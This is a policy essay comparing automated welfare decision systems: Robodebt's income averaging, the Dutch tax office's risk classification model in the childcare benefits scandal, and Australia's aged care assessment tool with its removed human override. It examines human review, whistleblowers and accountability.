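The process still involved people. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries. Their job was to handle the consequences of the calculation, and some staff told the Commission they felt poorly prepared even for this work.

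### Warnings from the front line

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, had worked under the old rules. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (quoted in Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). She called this collusion in a fraudulent act and took her concerns to her director.

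A year later Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied that others were misleading Campbell. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* quotes her as adding, "We should not be the ones stealing from our customers." According to The Canberra Times, senior officials met Taylor and told her they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change.

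Taylor sent her first warnings during the year of manual work, before the online system started. She was part of the process, understood the cases and had found the error, but her instructions stopped her from acting on it. A Centrelink worker described much the same restriction after automation to a journalist in January 2017, saying that officers could not check the system's results against evidence the recipient or employer had already provided.

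Luke Baker's job as an authorised review officer was to re-examine decisions. Debt teams had previously sent an explanation of how each debt arose, but under Robodebt he received none. He told the Commission that the debts seemed "bizarre or magical". Bannister reports in *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that staff had no training in how to review an averaged debt, and that managers told Baker the system was "working as intended" each time he raised a concern. The managers were right in the narrow sense that the software averaged people's incomes as its designers intended, but Baker was objecting to the averaging itself.

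"Ms Smith", the Commission's pseudonym for a customer service officer with more than 20 years at Centrelink, raised concerns after helping several distressed people. Her managers formally cautioned her and stopped her from serving customers who had questions about debts. Her moral concern led to her being distanced from recipients. Restrictions like hers would distort any comparison between staff who dealt with recipients and staff who did not.

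In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, staff also described pressure to perform, including "performance recovery plans" and failing assessments over minor matters. The DHS spokesman, Hank Jongen, denied that staff on income reviews had weekly targets and said the plans reflected each person's development needs. The Commission found that the scheme's decision-makers measured its success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved.

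### Did the staff become harder?

Taren Preston, a Centrelink social worker, returned from maternity leave to find that attitudes to people with debts had changed. She told the Commission that compliance officers had once taken extreme care to get a debt right to the cent. When she described the distress she was seeing after her return, the reply was "so sad, too bad". Bannister's *'So sad, too bad' response to robodebt impacts* attributes the phrase to senior officers, so it is poor evidence about the clerks who dealt with recipients.

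Other signs suggest that front-line staff became less sympathetic to recipients. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that Centrelink staff refused to review some debts unless the recipient produced payslips or bank statements. This must have looked callous to recipients, but the staff may have been following instructions.

Anonymous submissions to the Commission are more troubling. According to those described by Johnson (2023), front-line staff knew that they were taking part in illegal debt recovery, and their bosses knew too. If this is true, some people kept working on a scheme they thought unlawful. But the staff who wrote the submissions also feared repercussions, which is easy to understand given how Ms Smith was treated. Their conduct resembles that of Milgram's participants who continued under orders while visibly distressed. Another employee, who seems far from indifferent,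 reported being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder after hearing suicide attempts over the telephone.

No one can say how common any of these reactions was. The Commission warned against treating its witnesses as typical, and staff who never noticed the error, or noticed and did not care, had little reason to come forward. Nobody surveyed staff attitudes before and after the change. The testimony shows that some operators still cared about recipients and understood what was wrong, but that their concern and understanding were not enough to stop the debts.

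### The people who could have stopped it

The executives and ministers who could have ended Robodebt were much further from recipients than Taylor or Preston. This fits a version of the distance explanation in which managers, rather than operators, become detached from recipients. Power to Persuade's *Efficiency isn't enough* makes the related argument that the split between DHS and DSS let officials in one department filter out unwelcome advice from the other.

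However, many of the DSS officials who first objected were just as remote. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director there, called the proposal flawed because the law required DHS to assess income by the fortnight. Two months later his colleague Andrew Whitecross added that averaging conflicted with the purpose of fortnightly assessment, which was to pay people when they most needed support. Both could see this without meeting a recipient because they knew the law and its purpose.

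Resistance at DSS weakened once it was clear that the minister, Scott Morrison, wanted the savings. One of its deputy secretaries had opposed averaging in January 2015. The Commission accepted that she did not know DHS would go ahead with it, but concluded that she avoided asking too closely how the scheme would work without averaging, partly because the minister wanted it to proceed. She was no further from welfare recipients than she had been in January, so the change in political pressure explains her silence better than distance does. At DHS, the Commission found that a manager had deliberately worded the proposal to mislead Cabinet about averaging, which means the manager was aware of the problem.

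Ignorance also cannot explain what senior people did after January 2017, when criticism of the scheme was widespread in the press. By July 2017, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, knew of at least two suicides in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor, but he ordered no comprehensive review. If distance mattered at this point, it must have weakened his concern, since he already knew about the deaths.

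Some of the documents look like moral disengagement. "Recovery fee" is a euphemism for a penalty, and after one man's death Campbell and her deputy were mainly concerned with separating it from the scheme and agreed to "work on a narrative". But officials under attack would choose their words carefully even if they all felt terrible, and these executives had their own positions to protect. *Insight 3*, from the Australian Public Service Commission taskforce that investigated officials' conduct, supports Bauman better. When asked about ethics, respondents repeatedly mentioned careers without breaches of technical rules and promotion for "delivering" policies. This is close to what Bauman meant by technical responsibility, although they were defending themselves to investigators when they said it.

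### How much of the harm came from automation

The Commission concluded that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). The trade publication BTW Media argues instead that the decisive defect existed before the software, which only made that defect repeatable. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, likewise places the main responsibility for the illegality on legal and departmental leaders.

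The year of manual work supports the rival view. Staff were still handling the cases, yet DHS averaged far more incomes than before because the rules and the savings target had changed. An unlawful method and political pressure were therefore enough to produce wrongful debts. But at the old pace of 20,000 discrepancies a year, officers would have needed decades to produce hundreds of thousands of such debts.

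It is tempting to divide the blame on this basis, with the law and politics responsible for the error and the software for its scale. But the causes depended on each other. The government budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion, and the predicted savings relied on cutting human work out of most cases. If every discrepancy had needed an officer, the proposal would have promised much less money, and ministers might not have wanted it. (In the event the scheme saved an estimated $406 million and cost $971 million.)

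In February 2017, Tudge restored a manual step but kept averaging. In the last six months of 2016, about 20% of the initial letters had led to no debt. Under the revised program, about 48% did, according to the Attorney-General's Department. This suggests that the revision spared many people a debt, but Tudge made several other changes at the same time, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the manual step. Averaging was still used in more than half of the debts in the following years, since a person whose instructions call for averaging will average, as the software did.

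DHS stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that such figures could not prove an overpayment without other evidence. This advice ended the practice, with no sign that officials had become closer to recipients. That gives the rival explanation some support, but banning a method always ends the errors it causes, and executives who knew some recipients might have banned this one years earlier.

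The Commission's phrase "the human element" covers several things that officers used to do. They gathered evidence, and the loss of this step caused most of the false debts in cases like the worked example. They also noticed when somebody was in no state to deal with a demand. DHS tried to replace this with "vulnerability indicators", flags on a person's record that could lead to help from staff. One man who later died by suicide had no such flag in place, although DHS had learned in 2015 of his depression and suicidal thoughts. Software that relied on the flag could not make up for its absence, but an officer with the time and authority to act might have done so by reading the whole file.

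The Commission's finding is convincing if the human element means an investigation by someone free to conclude that there was no debt. If it means only that a person took part, the finding is much weaker, because Taylor took part in 2016 and wrongful debts still went out.

### Listening to staff, and sending executives to the counter

To close the gap between front-line staff and senior officials, the Commission recommended genuine consultation with front-line staff during the design of new programs (Recommendation 13.1) and better ways for them to give feedback, which managers would review and respond to (13.2). It also recommended that members of the Senior Executive Service, the top ranks of the public service, spend some time in front-line roles (23.6).

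Consultation at the design stage looks the most promising of these. Melissa Donnelly, the national secretary of the public sector union, says every front-line worker she spoke to thought it obvious from the first day that the system would not work. Their objections would have been much easier for the department to accept in 2014, when Robodebt was still a proposal, than in 2017, after ministers had promised the savings and praised the scheme in public.

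A feedback process would have helped less by itself. Taylor reached the head of her department and got a meeting. The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns, but the exchange could still have been recorded as consultation. Recommendation 13.2 would have made a difference only if someone had been required to investigate whether Taylor was right and had the power to halt the debts if she was.

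Recommendation 23.6 relies most directly on the distance explanation. An executive who spent a few weeks at a Centrelink counter in 2016 would have met people who could not find their old payslips, and might have understood Taylor's emails better. They might still not have told the minister. Andrew Podger, a former public service commissioner, argues that agency heads give less frank advice now that they serve five-year terms instead of holding permanent posts. He would give them more secure tenure, which treats the problem as one of incentives and would not reduce their distance from recipients.

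For their study *Robodebt and the limits of learning*, Daniel Casey and Maria Maley of the Australian National University used freedom of information requests to collect what leaders of more than 100 agencies told their staff about Robodebt in the immediate aftermath of the Commission's findings. Only four departments directly raised the problem of giving in too readily to ministers, according to the ANU Policy Brief *Making sense of Robodebt's failures is key to cultural reform*.

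## Scoring people before an official sees the file: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt's software calculated the debts itself, whereas the Dutch software in most accounts of the childcare benefits scandal only ranked applications by how likely they were to contain errors. An official then decided the cases at the top. On paper, Dutch parents still had the human check that Australians had lost. Yet the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud between 2004 and 2019, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), and ordered them to repay all the benefits they had received, sometimes over minor mistakes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from families caught up in the scandal, which brought down the cabinet in January 2021.

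### A rule, a fraud team and a model

Accounts of the scandal often fail to distinguish between a legal rule, a group of fraud investigators and a computer model. Toeslagen, the part of the tax office that pays allowances, applied the rule and ran the model. The investigators were a joint team from several divisions of the tax office.

Childcare allowance covers part of a family's childcare costs, and the parents pay the rest. Until October 2019, officials who found that a small part of the parents' share was unpaid, or that some information was missing, treated the whole claim as unfounded. The finance ministry described this practice to parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (8 December 2021).

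The rule hit poor families hardest because the state paid most of their childcare costs. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the state's share at up to 96% for low incomes and 33.3% for high ones. Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €12,000, and each fails to prove that it paid the last €100 of its own share.

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance received | €11,520 | €3,996 |
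| Family's own share | €480 | €8,004 |
| Repayment if the allowance covered only proven costs | €96 | €33 |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €11,520 | €3,996 |

A second fixed rule made this worse. Amnesty International reports that Toeslagen assumed, without checking, that parents it had labelled as fraudsters had acted deliberately or with gross negligence if they had to repay more than €3,000. Those parents could no longer repay in instalments.

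The investigators belonged to the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), which the tax office set up in 2013 to find organisations that helped people claim money improperly. When CAF suspected a childcare agency, Toeslagen could check all the parents who used it. In the best-known case, CAF 11 or "Hawaii", officials stopped the parents' payments and asked them for information. The national ombudsman found the treatment of 232 families disproportionately harsh. In another investigation, according to a University of Antwerp case summary, officials suspected about a hundred parents of Ghanaian origin and decided to investigate all 6,047 parents of Ghanaian origin in the country.

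People chose these groups using ordinary database searches. In its December letter, the ministry told parliament that the CAF checks did not use the model. Four months later it had to qualify this in its *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022). A screening team that helped decide when to open CAF investigations had added the model's scores to its assessments and could pass them on to investigators.

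The risk classification model selected individual applications for childcare allowance and rent allowance. Toeslagen ran it from April 2013 to November 2019 and formally abandoned it in July 2020. The University of Antwerp describes software that automatically stopped allowances when it detected the slightest mistake. But the ministry stated in its letters that officials always made the decision.

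### How an application reached an official

The fullest description of the process is in an earlier letter to parliament, dated 26 November 2021 and also titled *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

1. Staff chose a set of indicators and supplied thousands of past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect. The model calculated which combinations of indicators best separated the two groups. Toeslagen regularly added new examples, so the weights kept changing.
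2. Each month, before paying out, Toeslagen ran all its draft decisions through the model, which gave each one a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2.
3. Toeslagen selected the highest scores, taking as many as its staff had time to check. It then removed some cases, such as those in which the applicant had already lodged an objection.
4. An official checked each remaining application against the law, asked for documents if something seemed wrong, and decided.

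New applicants received nothing while they waited, sometimes for several months. People who already had an allowance kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. An applicant's chance of being checked depended partly on how many staff were free that month.

Some indicators were designed to catch mistakes. Rents are usually exact to the cent, so a rent divisible by ten might be a guess. Of the rent applications that officials checked, 42% listed a rent divisible by ten, compared with 6% of all rent applications. Other indicators described the household, including its income, its existing debts to Toeslagen, whether the parent had a partner, and how far the family lived from the childcare. The model weighed all the indicators together, and the ministry could not work out afterwards how much any one of them had added to a score.

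From 2014 to 2019, officials manually checked about 79,000 people whom the model had selected. Some were selected more than once, so there were about 92,000 checks. Most of these (66,000) concerned rent allowance, and 26,000 concerned childcare allowance, the benefit the scandal is named after.

### Nationality and income

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and people without it received a higher score. Dual nationals counted as Dutch. The ministry gives two reasons for including the indicator. Toeslagen was building the model during the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group claimed allowances in the names of people it had brought from Bulgaria. Staff had also noticed that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more errors.

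In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It ruled the same about the use of nationality in the search for organised fraud, where people did the selecting. Amnesty International calls the model's use of nationality racial profiling.

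The ministry's 2022 analysis compared the people whom officials checked with everyone who received the same allowance.

| | Childcare: checked | Childcare: all | Rent: checked | Rent: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% | 69% | 93% |
| Average income (applicant for childcare, household for rent) | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |
| Median time since receiving a Dutch citizen number | 2 years | 28 years | 2 years | 22 years |

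On these figures, an applicant without Dutch nationality was about six times as likely to be checked as one with it, for either allowance. The nationality indicator did not necessarily cause the whole difference. Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018, after it had lost most of its predictive value. In a sample month in 2019, people without Dutch nationality still accounted for 21% of the thousand highest childcare scores and under 5% of the rest. Other indicators can reproduce much the same pattern, especially the age of a person's citizen number, which Toeslagen included to show how long they had been in the country.

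Low income affected the score in a similar way. The ministry points out that poorer families receive the largest allowances and so can face the largest repayments. A small parental contribution also raised the score, because officials had found more errors in those applications. The families who pay small contributions are mostly poor.

The obvious response to an applicant who struggles with a form is to help. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry found that Toeslagen had built the model to find applications with a high risk of error, but had confused errors with fraud when using it.

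### At the official's desk

Officials who received a selected file knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. One advantage was that they could not follow the score more readily when it fit a stereotype, a possible bias that experimenters have tested for in people who receive advice from a machine.

The officials who reviewed these files probably knew that something had marked them as suspicious. They worked in a supervision team, and the ministry later found their assignments in the system under the label "high risk". An official who expects errors may read a missing payslip as a sign of dishonesty when a colleague handling a routine application would not.

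Withholding the reason also made the suspicion hard to disprove. An official who knew that the model had selected an application because the rent was a round number could check the lease and close the file. Without the reason, a correct lease could not rule out that the application had been selected for something else. Officials decided whether to ask for a few documents or for complete evidence covering a longer period. According to Amnesty International, Toeslagen consistently refused to tell parents what was wrong or missing. In 2021 Toeslagen ran a trial on 500 rent applications in which the official knew the reason for the selection and told the applicant.

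*Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) describes officials who depend on a system so completely that they have no independent reasons to overrule it. This only partly fits the Dutch officials, who could assess a childcare contract without the model but had no way to tell whether it had been right to single out the family.

Clearing a file probably also took more work than refusing it, because the official needed satisfactory evidence on every point to clear a claim, but one gap was enough to refuse it. The agency, now called Dienst Toeslagen, published evidence for this through the Senate in its study of manual handling, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Its sample included 100 childcare files that the model had selected and in which officials had stopped the allowance. Officials had written to 92 of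 these parents, and 88 had sent no reply or an incomplete one. The law required a reminder before any stop, but officials sent one to only six of the 88. Most of these families seem to have lost their allowance because evidence was missing, which was not always their fault, since Toeslagen sometimes lost documents.

### Did selected people fare worse?

The agency's 2024 study examined whether officials treated people more harshly when the model had selected them than when another kind of check had. Staff who had never handled the model's cases reviewed 2,400 files. The model had selected half of these, 600 for childcare allowance and 600 for rent allowance. The study compared the model's childcare files with applications that Toeslagen had checked only because the allowance was large, and its rent files with those of people whom an official had earlier flagged for further checks.

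The childcare results are more useful than the rent comparison, which failed because officials had often just finished checking the people in that group and wrote to only 12 of 600 for information.

| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Official telephoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Official sent a reminder after a missing or incomplete reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
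| Toeslagen entered the parent in its fraud register within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |
| Official flagged the parent for future manual checks | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |

The study found no sign that officials treated parents more harshly after the model selected them. These parents got more telephone calls and reminders than the comparison group. The exception was the flag for future checks, which sent every later application or change by that parent to an official. Where officials had stopped the allowance, they flagged 91 of 100 parents selected by the model and 51 of 100 in the comparison group. Where they had left it unchanged or raised it, they flagged fewer of the parents selected by the model, 10 of 200 compared with 47 of 200.

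The researchers picked equal numbers of files for each outcome, from stopped allowances to increased ones, so they could compare how officials had reached those outcomes but not how often. In the full data, officials reduced or stopped the allowance in 60% to 70% of the cases that the model selected. Both childcare groups consisted of people whom Toeslagen regarded as high risk. If such a label makes officials harsher, it could have affected both groups equally, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. The researchers did not reassess whether any decision was right.

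Two outside professors who supervised the work, Rick van Baaren and Peter van der Heijden, warned that officials might have been unnecessarily harsh towards every group. They recommended research into the causes of harshness, covering work instructions, leadership, and officials' own biases and motivation. Their question is close to whether the distance explanation or its rival is correct, which could not be settled from the agency's files.

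Officials had more discretion to investigate parents than to show leniency. The instructions let them decide when to flag a parent for future checks, and they could demand more evidence. But the law as Toeslagen applied it, with repeated backing from the highest administrative court, did not let them reduce a repayment in proportion to the mistake. A sympathetic official could telephone the parent or send a reminder, but could do little once the paperwork fell short.

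### Three safety failures

A family's trouble often continued long after the first check. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) analyses the tax office using system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the way a system's parts work together, and identifies three mechanisms.

The first was a lack of coordination. Several divisions could enter or change fraud warnings in a central register, each by its own standards. A caseworker who opened a warning could not tell who had entered, changed or acted on it.

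The second mechanism was a feedback loop. Toeslagen put people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence on a monitoring list, where they stayed for an average of 4.8 years. An official reviewed each new application or change they made, which created more chances to find mistakes. Until 2019, Toeslagen used data from the list to train its risk models. According to the ministry, the list had no automatic connection to the model, but officials' decisions about people on it became training examples. A decision to stop one parent's allowance over a missing document could therefore help raise the risk scores of similar parents. But the loop also reduced the influence of the nationality indicator as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality.

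The third was a misunderstanding about a tick-box called "1x1". Caseworkers ticked it when a case needed further assessment, but staff at the national debt collection centre thought it meant that fraud had been proven and that the person therefore had no right to a personal payment plan. These staff were far removed from both the family and the colleague who had ticked the box. That distance did harm by keeping information from them, and could have done so even if they cared no less about people in debt. A note explaining the box might have helped more than a meeting with the parents.

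### Warnings from inside

In December 2016 a manager at Toeslagen asked Sandra Palmen, one of its legal experts, to look into the coordination of the Hawaii case. In a memo of March 2017, she concluded that the tax office had acted culpably and advised it to change course completely and compensate the parents. The record of a later committee debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, confirms that the tax office did not follow her advice.

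At least ten officials received the memo in 2017. PwC, the accountancy firm that reconstructed the memo's history, found that one manager proposed handling it outside the usual teams, and that the task went to the manager who dealt with the ombudsman. There was a working group, and officials held more talks in June, for which the only minutes were lists of action points. Palmen left her post in May, but the management team asked her to keep discussing the case with them.

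Parliament received the memo only in October 2020, after a member asked for it. Earlier that year, government auditors had decided to leave it out of their report on the CAF cases. They had already traced the leadership's knowledge of the problems to February 2014, and they told PwC that the memo added nothing to that finding. If that date is right, senior officials let the practice continue for another five years after they knew of the problems.

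Like the officials who first objected to Robodebt, Palmen made a legal argument that did not depend on sympathy for the parents. Colleen Taylor had reported the Robodebt error from the front line in Australia, while Palmen raised her objection from a specialist position close to management. Neither had the authority to stop the practice she reported.

Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for allowances. In September 2025 her officials warned in a memo that affected parents were not receiving all the relevant documents. A spokesperson told de Kruif that the memo never reached her (*Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*).

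In July 2017 the tax office also wrongly told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select childcare applicants for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen corrected this in April 2019.

### Algorithm or fraud policy?

Parents were losing their allowances years before the tax office began using a risk-detection algorithm in 2013, and the CAF teams picked out whole groups without it. This is evidence against the common view, presented in *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), that the algorithm was the basis of the policy under which the office falsely branded about 26,000 people as deliberate frauds.

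Neither parliamentary inquiry treated the algorithm as the main cause. The 2020 inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the administration of childcare allowance had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the Dutch government acknowledged this. According to Amnesty International, which draws on that inquiry, the tax office had to recover enough money to pay for its new fraud detection methods, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

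The second inquiry, by the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, sought to explain why the scandal could happen. Its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), blames all three branches of the state, acting in a hardened political climate. It also found serious faults in the model, including the lack of statistical correction for bias, and concluded that using it had led to unequal treatment and stigma. Amnesty International, the model's best-known critic, likewise calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

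The way Toeslagen used the model supports the inquiries. Robodebt's software multiplied the number of cases, but the number of Dutch checks depended on how many staff were available. Without the model, the same officials would presumably have checked other people under the same rule. The model selected more than 80,000 people, but only about 5,500 of them had been officially recognised as victims of the scandal by January 2024, although it affected tens of thousands. In the agency's sample of childcare files, recognised victims were also about as common among parents selected by the model (146 of 500) as among those selected for a large allowance (145 of 500). These figures exclude files that researchers chose because the parent was a recognised victim.

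The model had more effect on who was harmed. It directed checks towards poor people and people without Dutch nationality, and the all-or-nothing rule made those checks ruinous. Even a lenient official could not have corrected the unequal selection, because each official saw one file at a time and the pattern was visible only across thousands of files.

Toeslagen gave up its strict reading of the law after October 2019 and stopped running the model in November, when it moved the staff to a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Because these changes came so close together, the end of the scandal cannot show how much each cause contributed.

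## Keeping an assessor who cannot overrule the result: Australian aged care and the law on human review

The Dutch officials judged families mainly from documents. In Australian aged care, the operator is an assessor who talks to the person concerned, for up to three hours in complicated cases. But since 1 November 2025, assessors have had to accept the level of home care funding that the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) produces, even if they think it is wrong. The case shows how much closeness to the affected person can achieve when the operator has almost no power to act on what they learn.

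### From the interview to the funding level

The IAT decides how much older people receive under Support at Home, a programme that pays for help such as nursing, cleaning and personal care in their own homes. There are eight ongoing funding levels, worth from roughly $11,000 to $78,000 a year. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), which it released under freedom of information law, describe most of the process:

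1. The assessor visits or telephones the older person and enters answers about their health, mobility and circumstances. The assessor can also use 11 established clinical questionnaires, on matters such as memory, depression and incontinence.
2. The assessor runs an algorithm. It considers what the person can do, how well their present help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complicated than similar ones. It assigns a funding level or finds the person ineligible. A separate algorithm sets their priority in the queue.
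3. The assessor writes a support plan, which recommends services that the person could use.
4. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to make the decision, checks the assessment and approves the level.
5. The older person, or a supporter registered to act for them, has 28 days to ask the department for a review.

Assessors can also write free-text notes, and during trials they told the department that they valued this. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the notes help with the support plan but never reach the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Two people with the same coded answers get the same level, even if the notes on one of them describe a danger that none of the questions covers.

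The software still has an override button. Under official guidance in May 2025, assessors could accept or adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025). The manual that took effect in November limits the button to a few purposes, such as end-of-life care or a move into a care home, and rules out using it to move someone from level 3 to level 4. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If so, the government had already made that decision when the May guidance was issued. Lynda Henderson, who was on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final system a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions, HelloCare (2026) reports.

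The department telephoned assessment organisations about the change the day before it started. Its staff had prepared an answer for anyone who asked what would happen if the client, the assessor or the delegate disagreed with a result. In it, the department offered the client a review but offered nothing to the assessor or the delegate. The department also planned to monitor use of the override button through its contracts with the organisations, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

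Politicians disagree about whether the law or only the guidance forbids an override. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) objected that rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which the guidance cites, never mentions overriding. The department's reading seems stronger. Delegates must follow the criteria in the rules, so if those criteria put someone at level 5, a delegate cannot lawfully choose level 6, even if the rules never mention an override.

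But rule 81-10 does not contain the whole calculation. An official noted in October 2025 that it left out the regression equations, the statistical formulas behind the compounding factors. Neither an older person nor her assessor could therefore work out her level from the rules.

### What the assessor still decides

At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, replied that they were a "check and balance" who made sure assessors had filled in the tool as they had been trained to. She said the assessor's decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that "this is an accurate representation of the individual that I have just assessed". Officials could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

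Greg Pugh, a more senior official, told the senators that the IAT "is only as strong as the information entered into it". That statement is true of any calculation, but it directs attention to the assessor. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* complains that the department forbids assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then blames them for those mistakes. These assessors risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

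A wrong level can come from wrong answers or from an algorithm that gives correct answers the wrong weight. The assessor is responsible only for the answers. The department could tell these causes apart by sending a second assessor to repeat a sample of interviews. If both assessors gave the same answers and clinicians still thought the level was wrong, the algorithm would be the cause.

Assessors keep some indirect influence because they choose the answers. An assessor who thinks the algorithm will underrate a frail man's needs could score his walking as slightly worse than it is. Housing staff in Boston did something similar when they coached favoured applicants to qualify as emergencies. If many assessors did this, unequal treatment would return where the department could not see it, and the inaccurate scores would distort the data the department uses to revise the algorithm.

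### The government's case

The government argues that a fixed result is fairer. Labor senator Nita Green put its case in full on 2 July 2026, answering Ruston (2026) in the Senate debate on the *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill*, the opposition's proposal to bring the override back.

Under the previous programme, she said, assessors had wide discretion over funding and priority. People with very similar needs received very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20% to 25% of packages nationally at level 4, the highest of the old levels, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. By November 2025, recipients had also built up $4 billion in unspent funds that could have paid for other people's care. The new system gives the same result for the same clinical characteristics everywhere,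 under rules that parliament scrutinised. The department estimated that an unlimited override would add five months to waiting times, and Sam Rae, the aged care minister, put its cost at $6 billion to $11 billion. Egan (2026) calls the cost claim unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

Discretion has produced arbitrary decisions elsewhere, as when a Dutch official refused a student a grant because he had arrived by car. When funding is limited, a generous decision for one person can also mean a longer wait for another. But the government's figures do not show that assessors treated similar people differently. The Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne pointed out in the same debate that some places may have more people with complex needs. The unspent money is also ambiguous, because recipients may have been saving it for when they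 became sicker, or may have been unable to find a care worker.

The department could test its claim using the more than 200,000 assessments it has from 2024–25, when assessors still had wide discretion over funding. If assessors gave different funding levels to people in different states who had given the same answers, the government would have much better evidence of unfairness.

The IAT converts answers into funding uniformly, but two assessors who judge the same woman's memory differently can still put her at different levels. About 24% of assessments take place by telephone, which may make some problems harder to notice.

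If the estimate of several billion dollars is right, assessors would often raise levels. Allman-Payne took the warning about cost as support for her view that the government had designed the tool to save money. But the estimate alone does not show whether the algorithm sets levels too low or assessors are too generous.

By 30 June 2026, medium-priority applicants were waiting five to six months, down from eight to nine, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies*. But the government had released 83,000 extra places over the previous year, which should have shortened waits under any method of assessment.

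### How often is the result wrong?

At the time of the Senate hearing, in the first half of 2026, the department had received about 800 requests for review since November. It had finalised 181 and reached a different decision in 24 of them, or 13%. By early June it had received 989 requests, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, and had finalised 606. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, lists these outcomes:

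| Outcome by early June 2026 | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Original decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Total of the listed outcomes | 541 |
| Total finalised, as stated | 606 |

The listed outcomes fall 65 short of the stated total, and Liao does not explain the gap. Of the 224 listed reviews in which the department either upheld or changed the assessment, it changed 59%. This high proportion is weak evidence about assessments in general, because people ask for a review when they already suspect a mistake. If assessments continued at about the 2024–25 rate, fewer than one in a hundred led to a request. Many other people may have had a poor result but not known they could challenge it, or been too ill to try.

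Most successful reviews probably changed the result because answers were corrected, not because a reviewer overruled the algorithm. The department regards the criteria in the rules as binding, so its reviewers presumably had to follow them too.

Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Its members earn more when clients receive more funding, and a collection of complaints cannot give an error rate. It is well established, however, that the IAT repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of motor neurone disease cases, in which people can deteriorate within months. The government announced a separate priority pathway for these cases on 3 June. The pathway helps everyone with the diagnosis, whereas an override would have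 helped only those whose assessor used it.

Tests of the algorithm itself would be better evidence, but the department's assurances about testing cover less than they seem to. It told assessment organisations that the algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments. Assessors collected the data during a three-month trial that began in April 2023. In a smaller trial in 2022, actors played the older people and assessors could still use the override.

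The department then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the 2023 data. Taylor Fry considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. It did not review the model, and it excluded from its scope whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker. It advised that such a system should run for a period without directly affecting funding.

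According to Ruston, the department confirmed in June 2026 that the 2023 trial had never tested the algorithm, which staff had developed and tested internally. This is compatible with what the department had told assessment organisations. Assessors tried out the questions, and staff later used their answers to build the algorithm. But none of this would show whether someone at level 4 can live safely at home on level 4 funding.

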